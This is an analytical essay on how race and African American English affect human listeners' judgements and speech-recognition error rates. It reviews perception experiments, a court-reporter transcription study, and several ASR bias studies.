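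In *Race-relevant cues influence the processing of linguistic variation*, Beyer, Renirie and Andresen (2024) describe that experiment and test whether something similar happens with whole sentences. They used sets of three sentences, such as "She is the tallest in the class", the AAE version "She the tallest in the class", and "She am the tallest in the class", which breaks the rules of both varieties. Students who spoke the mainstream variety, most of them white, judged whether each sentence was "plausible", which the researchers defined as both easy to understand and grammatically correct.

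When 72 students read the sentences on a screen, they rejected the AAE versions about as often as the ungrammatical ones. Another 72 heard the sentences from two women, a Black native speaker of AAE and a white native speaker of the mainstream variety, who each recorded all three versions. These students did not mark down the Black woman's standard sentences, and they accepted AAE sentences more often from her than from the white woman. These results are evidence against a general prejudice toward the Black speaker, which should have lowered her scores for every type of sentence. However, the white woman may have sounded unnatural reading AAE, and the test did not hold the sound constant because the voices were different.

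In a third experiment, 72 more students heard the recordings and chose which of two faces, one Black and one white, belonged to the speaker. They matched the face to the voice about 90 per cent of the time. But they chose the Black face for the Black speaker more often when she used an AAE sentence or a broken one than when she used a standard one. The white speaker's broken sentences had no such effect. The students therefore associated Black speakers with incorrect English as well as with AAE. This association is part of what Flores and Rosa describe, though listeners can expect mistakes from a speaker without hearing ones she didn't make.

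### When a Black face leads to milder ratings

Beliefs about a speaker's race can also lead listeners to rate the speech more highly. In one experiment, two groups of listeners rated recordings of children saying single words, paired with a Black child's face, a white child's face or no picture. Both groups rated the pronunciation as more accurate with the Black faces than with the white ones. The effect was generally strongest for words that listeners had judged to contain an error when there was no picture.

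The most likely explanation is that listeners made allowance for AAE. A child who says "tes" for "test" may be following the rules of a dialect or may be having trouble with the sound, and seeing a Black face makes the dialect seem the more likely reason. Yet none of the researchers' measures of what listeners knew or felt about AAE and race predicted their ratings. Listeners may instead have expected less of Black children. Lenient ratings can also harm a child with a real speech disorder, because the disorder may be missed.

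*What has been researched about implicit memory in speech-language-hearing pathology?* summarises a related experiment by Norotsky and colleagues (2023), in which postgraduate students of speech therapy rated disordered voices. The students judged both Black and white speakers' voices to be less severely disordered when the speaker was labelled as Black. Making allowance for dialect cannot explain this result, because a disordered voice is not a feature of AAE. These results support the general claim that race affects perception, but they do not show that listeners hear speech as more "deficient" when it is attributed to a Black speaker.

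### One speaker in two varieties

Another way to test the theory is to keep the speaker the same and change the dialect. *Dialect on Trial* (2022) reports an experiment designed in response to Flores and Rosa's call to study the listener. A 32-year-old Black professor from California, who spoke both AAE and the mainstream variety, recorded a two-minute account of his weekend in each. The account resembled an alibi in a criminal case. Each of 116 undergraduates heard one version and was told nothing about the speaker.

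Most listeners thought the speaker was Black, had no college degree and came from a lower- or working-class background. Those who heard the AAE version were more likely to think he was Black, thought him less educated, and rated him more likely to be involved in a gang. But listeners' judgments of his credibility, trustworthiness and social class did not differ between the versions.

Speaking the mainstream variety therefore prevented some unfavourable judgements of him but made no difference to others. This mixed result fits the weaker version of Flores and Rosa's claim, that both race and linguistic form matter. It gives less support to the stronger version, because changing the form changed what listeners thought about gangs and education. The result also does not show that race caused the remaining judgements, since no white speaker told the same story. Something in the story or in the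 man's delivery may have led listeners to misjudge a professor's education.

### Court reporters in Philadelphia

Court reporters have more reason than students in a laboratory to get every word right, because they transcribe what people say in court for a living and their certifying organisations require them to be 95 or 98 per cent accurate. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how well 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, a third of the city's official pool, transcribed AAE.

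Nine native speakers of AAE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. Each court reporter heard every sentence twice, had ten seconds to write it down, and then tried to paraphrase it in "classroom English". The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court. Even so, none of them reached 95 per cent accuracy, according to Jones and Kalbfeld's account of their study. On average they got 82.9 per cent of words and 59.5 per cent of whole sentences right. In 31 per cent of cases the transcript changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. The reporters paraphrased only 33 per cent of the sentences correctly.

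Many of the mistakes look like attempts to hear mainstream English. One reporter wrote "He a delivery man", which has a null copula, as "he's Larry, man". AAE speakers also use a stressed "been" for something that happened long ago, so "That cop partner been got transferred" means that the partner was transferred some time back. *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (Owens, 2019) describes a reporter who wrote this as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". The reporter evidently caught the sounds but didn't know the construction, and so took "been" for a name.

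The test was artificial in some respects. The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019), which printed a letter from two court reporters' associations, described it as based on "selected sentences". In a trial, the reporter would know what the case was about and could ask a witness to repeat something. Reporters are supposed to do this under Philadelphia's rules, but many told the researchers that they felt discouraged from asking.

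Black reporters did not transcribe significantly more accurately than white reporters. Only about seven of the reporters were Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and Owens reports that the Black reporters did paraphrase better. Among the seven lawyers also tested, the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others. One white reporter understood the stressed "been" every time. Knowing AAE seems to have mattered more than the listener's race, and a Black reporter does not necessarily know it well. Jones and Kalbfeld add that Black reporters distanced themselves from the speakers and often remarked that they "don't speak like that".

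That attitude fits Flores and Rosa's view that a Black listener can also occupy the position of the white listening subject. *Perceptions of Black Children's Narrative Language* describes a similar pattern among adults who rated children's stories. Black raters tended to score the stories higher than white raters did, but the adults as a whole found departures from the mainstream variety less acceptable in formal settings.

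### Unfamiliarity and prejudice

Unfamiliarity could explain most of what the court reporters got wrong. A person can write "Ben" for "been" without ill will. The reporters' certification tests relied mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, and nobody had trained them in AAE. Jones and Kalbfeld stress that this lack of training frustrated the reporters, who strongly wanted to improve.

The same reporters also expressed prejudice. Many assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals, and many wished that they spoke "better" English. Jones and Kalbfeld argue that the reporters blamed the speakers for their own failure to understand. The concept of the white listening subject describes this reaction well, but the reaction may have come after the mistake. Beyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that difficulty following someone's speech can make listeners view that person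 negatively. In that case, some of the prejudice would have resulted from unfamiliarity rather than caused the errors.

Bias against AAE could also lead to misunderstanding, because people who consider it bad English have little reason to learn its rules or to suspect that they have misunderstood it. Jones told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that speakers of other dialects usually assume they understand AAE "whether or not they actually do". In *Language on Trial*, King and Rickford (2023) consider it unclear how much of the difficulty with accented speech comes from real misunderstanding and how much from bias.

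The Philadelphia study could not settle this because every speaker in it was a native speaker of AAE. Comparing them with white speakers of another unfamiliar variety would help. If reporters made as many errors transcribing the white speakers, unfamiliarity might be enough to explain the errors with AAE. If they also thought better of the white speakers, race would be a likelier explanation for the contempt. The researchers told Owens that they planned to study Appalachian English next.

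## Three ways a machine could count as a white listening subject

In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue that a speech recogniser can be a white listening subject, and call recognisers "algorithmic listening subjects". This is not obvious, because a court reporter can see a witness and form an opinion of her, while a recogniser usually receives only sound and has no opinions about who speaks properly. The paper is conceptual, reports no new experiment, and covers many languages besides AAE.

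### The case for an "algorithmic listening subject"

Cunningham and colleagues start from the premise that people train, test and release recognisers under social assumptions about which speech is ordinary. They say these assumptions favour prestige varieties, the ones a society associates with power, and conclude that a recogniser listens from the same position, "through a narrow institutional ear".

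The people who build a speech recognition system have to choose the recordings, write instructions for the transcribers and decide when the system is accurate enough to sell. Even a team that uses whatever recordings are available determines whose speech the system will learn most about. Cunningham and colleagues call such decisions "linguistic policies". The term covers training data, measures of accuracy and the probabilities a model assigns to sequences of words. For example, even a fluent speaker in Nairobi who mixes Swahili and English may get a low confidence score because the model gives mixed sentences a low probability.

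Cunningham and colleagues argue that the assumptions favour prestige varieties, citing datasets with too much standard speech, pronunciation models that follow prestige norms, and error thresholds based on the system's performance for the dominant group. The evidence for these is uneven. Researchers have documented the shortage of AAE in major speech datasets. Separate pronunciation models belong mostly to older recognisers, though a network like Whisper can learn the same norms from its recordings. The thresholds are hard to check because, according to *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022), companies such as Amazon and Google do not publish detailed documentation of the recognisers they sell. Cunningham and colleagues also overstate the gap in one example, which gives a WER of 5 per cent for the mainstream variety and 35 per cent for AAE. Koenecke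 and colleagues, whom they cite, found a roughly twofold gap.

Even if both premises are true, they only establish a bias toward prestige speech. A recogniser with that bias would also do badly on a white speaker from rural Appalachia, as one would expect from standard language ideology. To show that the listening subject is specifically white, Cunningham and colleagues need a further premise about race, for example that developers neglected AAE because of who speaks it. They take the connection between race and listening from Rosa and Flores and do not demonstrate it separately for ASR.

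### Voice assistants that "discipline" their users

Cunningham and colleagues also draw on Halcyon Lawrence, a speech technology researcher from Trinidad. Voice assistants often misunderstood her accent, and she argued that they "discipline" people into speaking differently.

In Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don’t You Understand More People Like Me?*, a journalist describes how she and her three-year-old daughter asked a Google smart speaker for Bollywood songs. It played the right song about half the time. After several days, she noticed they were both pronouncing the Hindi titles with an American accent. Lawrence told her the device was disciplining them. When an assistant misunderstands a request, it carries on as though it had understood, so the person has to change how they speak. Lawrence compared this to the language discipline of colonial rule. She also told Scientific American that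 she could not "negotiate" with these devices unless she adapted her speech.

Adapting did not always work, either. The historian Mar Hicks, who co-edited the book containing Lawrence's chapter "Siri Disciplines", recalls in *Remembering Professor Halcyon Lawrence* that Lawrence could speak slowly and over-enunciate when a person struggled with her accent, but that this rarely helped with machines. Lawrence blamed the designers, who she thought had chosen to build machines that do not adjust to speakers.

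These accounts are better evidence of pressure to adapt than of any benefit from adapting. The journalist did not know whether the American accent had improved her results, and when she switched the device to Indian English, it understood her no better. The accounts are not about AAE, but Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study in which African Americans reported changing their speech so that a recogniser would understand them. *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Choi and Choi, 2025) calls this effort "linguistic labor" and distinguishes it from ordinary code-switching, in which people change how they speak for social reasons and the other person can adapt too.

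Discipline in Lawrence's sense doesn't require anyone to think the speaker deficient. The teacher who complained about "he was" thought poorly of her pupils' English, but a smart speaker that plays the wrong song has no opinion of the person who asked for it. Choi and Choi argue that errors can be disrespectful without anyone intending it if they consistently affect people whom society already marginalises. That may make the errors unjust, but it does not show that a recogniser perceives speakers as Flores and Rosa describe.

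### Developers as managers of language

Markl and McNulty focus on the people who build the software. They borrow the idea of "language management", which means trying to influence how people use language or what they think of it. A government does this when it makes a language official. According to Markl and McNulty, developers do it when they choose whose speech to train and test a system on, usually without seeing the choice as a policy.

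Their main example comes from a book by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. In 2015, someone working on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, asked a supervisor why AAE was not a priority when the company was adding support for other varieties, such as Singaporean English. The supervisor replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This is one former employee's recollection, and it does not show that the supervisor made the decision or that other companies reasoned similarly. But the reply is the closest this literature comes to the missing premise about race, because the reason it gives for neglecting AAE is about the people who speak it and not the difficulty of recognising it.

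Markl's later paper, *Defining language and managing its use* (2025), argues that the products themselves manage language, because they work for some ways of speaking and not for others. Siri's menu offers about 40 language varieties, many of them labelled by country, such as "English (United States)". A menu organised by country has no natural place for a variety such as African American English, which is associated with race rather than country. Since 2024, people who select Indian English have been able to mix English with any of nine Indian languages, so Apple can evidently support speech that departs from a single standard when it decides to.

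### Reacting to race itself

A speech recogniser could count as a white listening subject in three ways. On the literal reading, its transcripts would vary with the speaker's race even if the pronunciations and grammar in the recording were the same. On the inherited reading, it reproduces how the people who transcribed its training data heard speech. On the institutional reading, its makers' choices set one variety as the norm. These could all be true of the same system. A simpler explanation for the errors is that developers trained it on too little AAE, and that it would do just as badly on any other variety that was equally rare in the training data.

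The literal reading is closest to Flores and Rosa's claim that listeners can hear standard forms as mistakes. Voices contain clues to race, which students in Beyer and colleagues' experiment used to match voices to faces. A recogniser could learn to use similar clues, even without a photograph of the speaker. If voices with those clues mostly came with unusual words or careless transcripts in its training data, it might transcribe even a standard sentence differently when the clues were present.

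This reading predicts extra errors for Black speakers who use only standard forms. To test it, researchers have to compare recordings of Black and white speakers that match in wording, pronunciation and audio quality. Matching the words alone isn't enough, because people can pronounce the same words differently. Even with all three matched, a remaining gap in errors could come from another kind of data shortage, too few Black voices in the training data.

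A better test would keep the sound constant, as the photograph experiments did. A researcher could play a system the same recording of a standard sentence twice, once after a passage of AAE and once after a passage of mainstream speech from the same speaker. The earlier passage could serve the same purpose as the photograph in a system like Whisper, whose output depends partly on the preceding words. If the system transcribed the sentence less accurately after the AAE passage, it would be reacting to something outside that sentence. It might instead transcribe the sentence more accurately, as some human listeners do when they have reason to expect AAE.

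### Copying the transcribers

Because training treats the human transcript as correct, a recogniser can learn the transcriber's mistakes. If a developer had used transcripts by the Philadelphia court reporter who wrote "Ben" for "been", training would have penalised the network for outputting the right word. In their 2025 review of research on ASR and AAE, Cunningham and colleagues list this among the risks to AAE speakers, since annotators who do not know the variety may mislabel its forms.

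The inherited reading predicts that a recogniser will make the same corrections as its transcribers. If they tended to write "he is a pastor" for "he a pastor", it should tend to insert "is" too. But a language model trained on edited prose could cause the same insertion even if no transcriber misheard anything. Researchers could separate these causes by training two copies of a recogniser on the same AAE recordings, one with word-for-word transcripts and the other with tidied ones. If the second copy inserted "is" more often, it would have learned this from the transcripts. An account based only on hours of recordings would not explain that difference.

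The prediction should also be weaker for systems such as wav2vec 2.0, which transcribers can influence mainly through fine-tuning.

A machine that copies a transcriber does not necessarily copy a white listening subject, because transcribers also tidy up white speakers' speech, for instance by writing "going to" for "gonna". Flores and Rosa's theory would apply more clearly if transcribers corrected Black speakers more often than white speakers who used the same forms.

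### Setting one variety as the norm

Cunningham and colleagues' argument supports the institutional reading best. Flores and Rosa set a precedent for it in their discussion of New York's English proficiency exam, where the relevant judgements were also those of the designers.

On this reading, the gap should persist as models and training sets grow. If a company trains a larger model on more of the same kind of speech and approves it with the same tests, the norm stays the same. The gap should shrink when the makers decide that performance on AAE matters.

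The data-shortage account makes different predictions about scale depending on whether the problem is too few hours of AAE or too small a share. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech. If AAE had made up just 1 per cent of that, the system would have learned from 6,800 hours of it, more than forty times the length of CORAAL. If hours matter, growth on this scale should narrow the gap even if nobody deliberately adds AAE. If the share matters, the model may still give ambiguous sounds mainstream interpretations however large it gets. Markl and McNulty take the second view and argue that developers need balanced data, not data that merely reflect each group's share of the population. A gap that survives scaling would therefore count against only the version based on hours. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but were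 not consistently less affected by individual AAE features.

The accounts also differ on whether it helps to adapt one's speech:

| | Data shortage | Literal | Inherited | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do extra errors persist when Black speakers use standard forms? | Only if their voices or accents are also rare in the data | Yes | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Do outputs copy transcribers' corrections? | No particular reason to | No particular reason to | Yes | Yes, if the makers' rules call for tidy transcripts |
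| Does the gap outlast growth in scale? | Not if enough AAE comes with it | Possibly | Yes, if new transcripts repeat the old corrections | Yes, until the makers change their priorities |
| Does adapting one's speech help? | Yes | Only partly | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a problem for applying the whole of Flores and Rosa's theory to machines. They argued that racialised people gain little by changing how they speak. If a Black speaker gets an accurate transcript as soon as she switches to Mainstream US English, the recogniser is more like the people in *Pygmalion* who took Eliza Doolittle for a duchess because of how she spoke. Lawrence's difficulties do not settle the matter, because speaking slowly with a Trinidadian accent is different from speaking with an American one, and a system trained on ordinary speech may have had few examples of over-enunciation.

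### Why the data are missing

The institutional reading is compatible with the data-shortage account, since a shortage of data can be the immediate cause of recognition errors and institutional decisions the underlying cause. Markl and McNulty accept that the errors come from too little AAE in the training data, and use language policy to explain why there is so little. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) write that the gap does not "simply reflect data availability", but they also call the selection of training data one of the most consequential policy decisions. They seem to object mainly to explanations that stop at the data shortage. They also dislike the term "low-resource language", because it can hide the neglect that left a language short of resources.

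Text filtering is an example of a norm creating a shortage. Mojarad and Tang cite research showing that AAE makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in open collections used to train language models. Common "quality" filters remove AAE more often than mainstream English. Developers therefore lost some of the AAE available to them by applying a rule about what good text looks like.

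A shortage of recordings can also make itself worse. Companies train their software partly on recordings from customers, which leaves out people who cannot afford the devices. If people the software misunderstands stop using it, the company gets even fewer of their recordings and corrections. Lawrence called this "a no-win situation" in her interview with Mother Jones, since Black people who avoid voice assistants are easier for companies to overlook.

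Other shortages have less to do with anyone's view of AAE. Mozilla's Common Voice project collects recordings from volunteers and has no premium market to serve. Yet in 2022 it did not let contributors select AAE as their accent, and Mozilla's recogniser, trained on these recordings, made more errors on AAE than on the mainstream variety. Markl and McNulty consider the lack of a policy a policy in itself, because it tends to favour the already dominant variety. This is a reasonable description of the effect, but it risks being too easy as an explanation, since both a decision to exclude AAE and a failure to think about it would confirm the institutional reading. AAE speakers are also a minority of Americans, so even a proportional sample would contain much more mainstream speech.

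### Whether the institutional reading predicts anything of its own

A sceptic can turn this into a more general objection. Imagine a researcher who knows a recogniser's design and every recording, transcript and line of text that went into it. If she then learned that a manager had dismissed AAE as unprofitable, her forecast of its errors would not change:

P(errors | design, data, makers' motives) = P(errors | design, data)

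The motives affect the errors only through the system's design and data. On this view, the data-shortage account is enough to predict the errors, and the institutional reading adds only history.

However, the equation takes the data as given, which nobody can do for systems that do not exist yet. Researchers could still use the institutional reading to predict which varieties companies will collect and whether they will use the AAE recordings they already have. Cunningham and colleagues propose a study that would help by comparing how the major platforms define supported languages and correct transcripts.

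*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, makes a more precise prediction. It predicts that minority accents will be more prone to large setbacks from one generation of systems to the next, so the gap between them and mainstream speech will not reliably shrink. The prediction is based on how developers use benchmarks, which are shared sets of test recordings, partly to check that a new system has not become worse at something an older one did well. In the technical reports the paper examined, only 12 of 61 evaluations took any account of accent diversity, while Mainstream US English was always included. A team busy adding new languages would therefore notice a loss of accuracy on mainstream speech but could easily miss one on a minority accent. Results for 16 systems largely matched the prediction, though the accents tested were mostly second-language and regional ones,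 not AAE.

A shortage of data could also explain such setbacks. A model trained on few examples of an accent may handle it unreliably, so that small changes in training shift its score a lot. To separate the explanations, two teams could each develop a recogniser from the same data, with only one team required to pass a test on AAE before release. That team might choose different settings or reject versions that the other would have accepted. If its system ended up with a smaller gap, the makers' priorities would have affected the result, since both teams had the same AAE recordings.

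## Do errors follow race, dialect or recording quality?

If a recogniser reacted to race itself, as the literal reading says, Black speakers would get extra errors even when they used few AAE features. To test this, researchers have to separate race from dialect, and both from recording quality. Most later researchers start from the comparison in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The team tested the systems that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft offered at the time. The error rates are out of date, but the team's checks on possible causes are still useful.

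### Five commercial systems in 2020

The Black speakers came from three CORAAL sites: Washington, Princeville and Rochester. The white speakers came from Voices of California, a collection of similar interviews, and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County. Koenecke and colleagues cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They then matched the two sets by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. This left 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all.

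The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, scored 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, scored 0.45 and 0.23. If a transcript with a WER above 0.5 is considered unusable, 23 per cent of the clips from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6 per cent of those from white speakers.

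Black men had the highest error rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. In a sample of the clips, the Black men also used more AAE features per word than the Black women. This is a first hint that dialect matters as well as race, although earlier researchers found that recognisers do somewhat worse on men's conversation in general.

### Were the words or the grammar to blame?

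A recogniser cannot output a word that is missing from its vocabulary, so Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used more such words. They had no access to the companies' word lists, so they collected every word that each system produced anywhere in the test and checked how many of the speakers' words were among them. Google's vocabulary included at least 98.7 per cent of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6 per cent of those that white speakers used. The other systems' figures were similar, so missing words could not explain the gap.

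Next they looked at language models, using a measure called perplexity. For a transcript of N words, it is

perplexity = exp( −[log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)] / (N − 1) )

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the next word after seeing the earlier ones. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 50 equally likely words. A lower figure is better.

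Koenecke and colleagues did not have access to the companies' own language models, so they used three public ones. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. The researchers concluded that the language models were not causing the gap and that, if anything, the Black speakers' clips should have been easier to transcribe.

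However, the averages hide a problem with AAE grammar. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from" and 20 for "where are they from". Black speakers' speech still had lower perplexity on average, partly because they used fewer different words (5,651, against 6,280 for white speakers), and a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict.

AAE grammar was also rare in the clips. A linguist annotated 150 of them, averaging 47 words each, and found about 3.5 AAE pronunciations per clip but only 0.5 AAE grammatical features. A language model can therefore do well on a whole clip and still cause an error at the one place where the speaker leaves out "is". The perplexity check is good evidence that grammar did not cause most of the gap in 2020, but it does little to rule out that grammar caused some errors.

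### The same phrases from Black and white speakers

With vocabulary and grammar apparently ruled out, sound was the remaining possible cause. Koenecke and colleagues searched the transcripts for phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that had been said by both a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. They found 206 matches.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
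|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Error rates were again about twice as high for Black speakers. The researchers traced the gap to the acoustic models and thought the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data.

These figures don't prove the literal reading, because the comparison can't separate race from pronunciation. The transcribed phrases are the same, but the speakers may have used different vowels, dropped different consonants or spoken with a different rhythm. CORAAL's standard spelling hides most of these differences, and Koenecke and colleagues also changed "aks" to "ask".

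The matched-phrase comparison also can't measure the effect of grammar. White speakers rarely say "he a pastor", so a search for phrases that both groups used will leave out most AAE grammar. Averaged over the five systems, the gap in error rates between the groups was about 10 percentage points on the matched phrases and 16 on the full clips. Grammar may explain part of that difference, but the short phrases may also just have been easier for everyone.

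### Why Rochester matters

Black speakers who use few AAE features are a better test of the literal reading, and Koenecke and colleagues found some in Rochester, New York. The researchers measured dialect density, the number of AAE features divided by the number of words. For example, a speaker from Princeville said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." A linguist counted five features in these 13 words, a density of 0.38. Three were pronunciations, including a "d" sound at the start of "that". The other two were the missing "-s" on "name" and the word "done", which marks the change as complete.

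| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington | 39 Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 0.18 | Not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 0.15 | Not measured |

Error rates fell as dialect density fell, and in Rochester, where density was lowest, the median error rate was only two percentage points above Sacramento's. A system that penalised Black speakers for their race should have done clearly worse in Rochester than in California. The median rates for Rochester and Washington were 11 points apart, although all the speakers in both cities were Black. This is the study's best evidence against the literal reading.

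The Rochester result does not rule out a small effect of race. Thirteen speakers are too few to represent Black residents of Rochester, let alone Black speakers of mainstream English generally, and their error rate was still slightly higher than that of either white group. Something else, such as simpler vocabulary, could have made their interviews easier to transcribe and hidden a penalty. A recogniser also receives only the voice, and nobody checked whether these speakers sounded Black to listeners. If they did not, a penalty for "Black-sounding" voices would barely have affected their error rate.

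### Missing verbs and shortened words

Dialect density gives every feature equal weight. Mojarad and Tang measured the null copula ("he a pastor") and consonant cluster reduction ("tes" for "test") separately. They took 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from all eight parts of CORAAL. An utterance here is a stretch of speech between two pauses, so it may be shorter than a sentence. They gave each system at least 30 seconds of speech around each utterance for context.

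They tested five open systems: two versions of Kaldi (an older design with a separate language model), two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, and the smallest English version of Whisper. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points each feature added to an utterance's WER.

| System | Overall WER | Added by null copula | Added by cluster reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training data | 56.4% | 9.7 | 1.3 |
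| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 | 2.7 |

The null copula had a large effect in every system. The effect of cluster reduction was small, and for four of the five systems it disappeared when Mojarad and Tang counted each utterance only once. Cluster reduction mainly affected the shortened word. The odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times higher when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster. When both features occurred in one utterance, their combined effect was roughly the sum of the two.

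The utterances with and without the verb came in different proportions from different CORAAL sites, and the analysis did not adjust for site, so some of the apparent effect of the null copula may come from older or noisier recordings. In utterances that also contained a consonant cluster, the effect was smaller, between 3 and 9 points. Part of the effect may also depend on how testers score an inserted "is". One extra error adds 10 points to the WER of a ten-word utterance, which could account for much of the difference.

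The small effect of cluster reduction is also uncertain because Mojarad and Tang used software to label whether a speaker had dropped the consonant. When two people checked a sample, the software's labels matched one person's 64 per cent of the time and the other's 41 per cent. The two people agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. Labelling errors tend to make a real effect look smaller, because they put some full pronunciations in the "reduced" group and vice versa.

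An earlier study by the same researchers gave similar figures for pronunciation. In 2025, Mojarad and Tang tested the large wav2vec 2.0 model on the 1960s Washington interviews and found that cluster reduction added 2.6 to 3.1 points, while saying "-in" for "-ing", as in "walkin", added 3 to 4. Only 7.9 per cent of the wrong words were near neighbours of the intended word, such as "guess" for "tes". With an outside language model the share fell to 3.3 per cent, but the researchers had trained that model partly on transcripts of the same interviews, which gave it an unusual advantage.

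All the speakers in both studies were Black, so race cannot explain why the systems made more errors on some utterances than on others. The studies can't show whether race has an effect of its own, because they included no white speakers for comparison. They also left out the large versions of Whisper that many people use.

### Did the 2020 study get grammar wrong?

Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that the sound of speech mattered and grammar apparently did not, whereas Mojarad and Tang's largest effect is grammatical. These results can be reconciled because the two teams asked different questions. Koenecke and colleagues asked what caused the average gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. A null copula can greatly increase errors where it occurs but contribute little to that average gap because it does not occur often. Cluster reduction is much more common, so its small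 effects can add up.

Cluster reduction is also only one way AAE can sound different. The 2020 team mentioned rhythm, pitch and vowel length as other possible causes of the gap on matched phrases, and Mojarad and Tang measured none of these. Pronunciation as a whole could therefore have a large effect even if dropped consonants have a small one.

Habitual "be" gives clearer evidence that grammar causes errors. The "be" in "I be in my office by 7:30" (meaning "I usually am") sounds the same as the one in "I will be in my office", so its pronunciation alone should not make it harder to recognise. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang compared 376 cases of habitual "be" in CORAAL with 2,974 other uses. Given one utterance at a time, Google's system correctly recognised 33 per cent of the habitual cases and 72 per cent of the others. DeepSpeech,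 Mozilla's open system, correctly recognised 8 per cent and 39 per cent.

The difference remained after Martin and Tang controlled for background noise, the speed of speech and errors in the surrounding words. They counted a transcript as wrong if it kept "be" but changed the construction, as in "I'll be" for "I be". Some of these errors may have begun with sound, since the "'ll" in "I'll be" can be very faint. But a system that outputs "I'll be" every time has learned to favor mainstream grammar over the grammar of African American English.

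Giving Google's system the speaker's whole turn instead of a single utterance raised its accuracy on ordinary "be" from 72 to 77 per cent but lowered it on habitual "be" from 33 to 29 per cent. DeepSpeech improved on both, so the drop may be peculiar to Google's system, but it fits the idea that context can bias a transcript towards mainstream English.

### Is the missing consonant really missing?

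One explanation for the errors is that AAE pronunciations give any listener fewer acoustic cues. Researchers can examine this by probing a speech recogniser. They freeze the model and train a small program to predict some fact from the numbers a layer produces. If the program succeeds on new speakers, that layer must contain information about the fact.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, used 6,760 words from Washington and Detroit. Both models' layers contained enough information to distinguish reduced consonant clusters from full ones with high accuracy. They also kept cues to the dropped consonant, such as whether an "n" came from a word ending in "nt" or "nd".

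So some information survives when a speaker shortens a word, and at least some of the errors must arise later, when the system turns its internal numbers into text. However, the researchers fed in the whole utterance, so some of the cues may have come from neighbouring sounds and words rather than the "n". Those cues would still help a recogniser, but they would be weaker evidence of what a listener could hear in the consonant itself.

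### One town, two sets of recordings

Princeville had the highest error rate in the 2020 study and was the only site where interviewers used cassette tape. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, suspected that the tape contributed to the errors. They tested a large version of Whisper on short utterances from CORAAL and got a WER of 56 per cent for Princeville, roughly double the figures for the two sites in Georgia.

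They then found a documentary, *This Side of the River*, for which a professional crew had interviewed people from the same town. Whisper's WER was 29 per cent on 316 utterances by Black residents in the film. Li and colleagues concluded that recording quality had distorted earlier results. They call this "confounding by provenance": a recording's source affects both its dialect and its sound quality, so the effects of one are easily mistaken for those of the other.

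The comparison is suggestive, but the film and CORAAL differ in more than equipment. The film's speakers were not matched to the people in CORAAL. Its makers could choose the clearest speakers and cut everything else, and people may speak more carefully in front of a camera. Nobody counted the AAE features in the film. Li and colleagues also found that Princeville's transcripts were unusual as text. Small language models trained on other CORAAL sites generally predicted Princeville's interviews less accurately than the rest, a difference that tape hiss cannot explain.

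Cassette recordings can't explain the whole gap in the 2020 study either. Its Washington interviews were recorded digitally in 2016, but their median WER was 0.31, compared with 0.15 and 0.18 at the Californian sites. Transcribers marked unintelligible speech in 16 per cent of the CORAAL clips and 11 per cent of the Californian ones, which suggests the CORAAL clips were somewhat harder for people too. But when Koenecke and colleagues removed clips with such problems, their results hardly changed. Recording quality probably widened the gap, especially for Princeville, without creating it.

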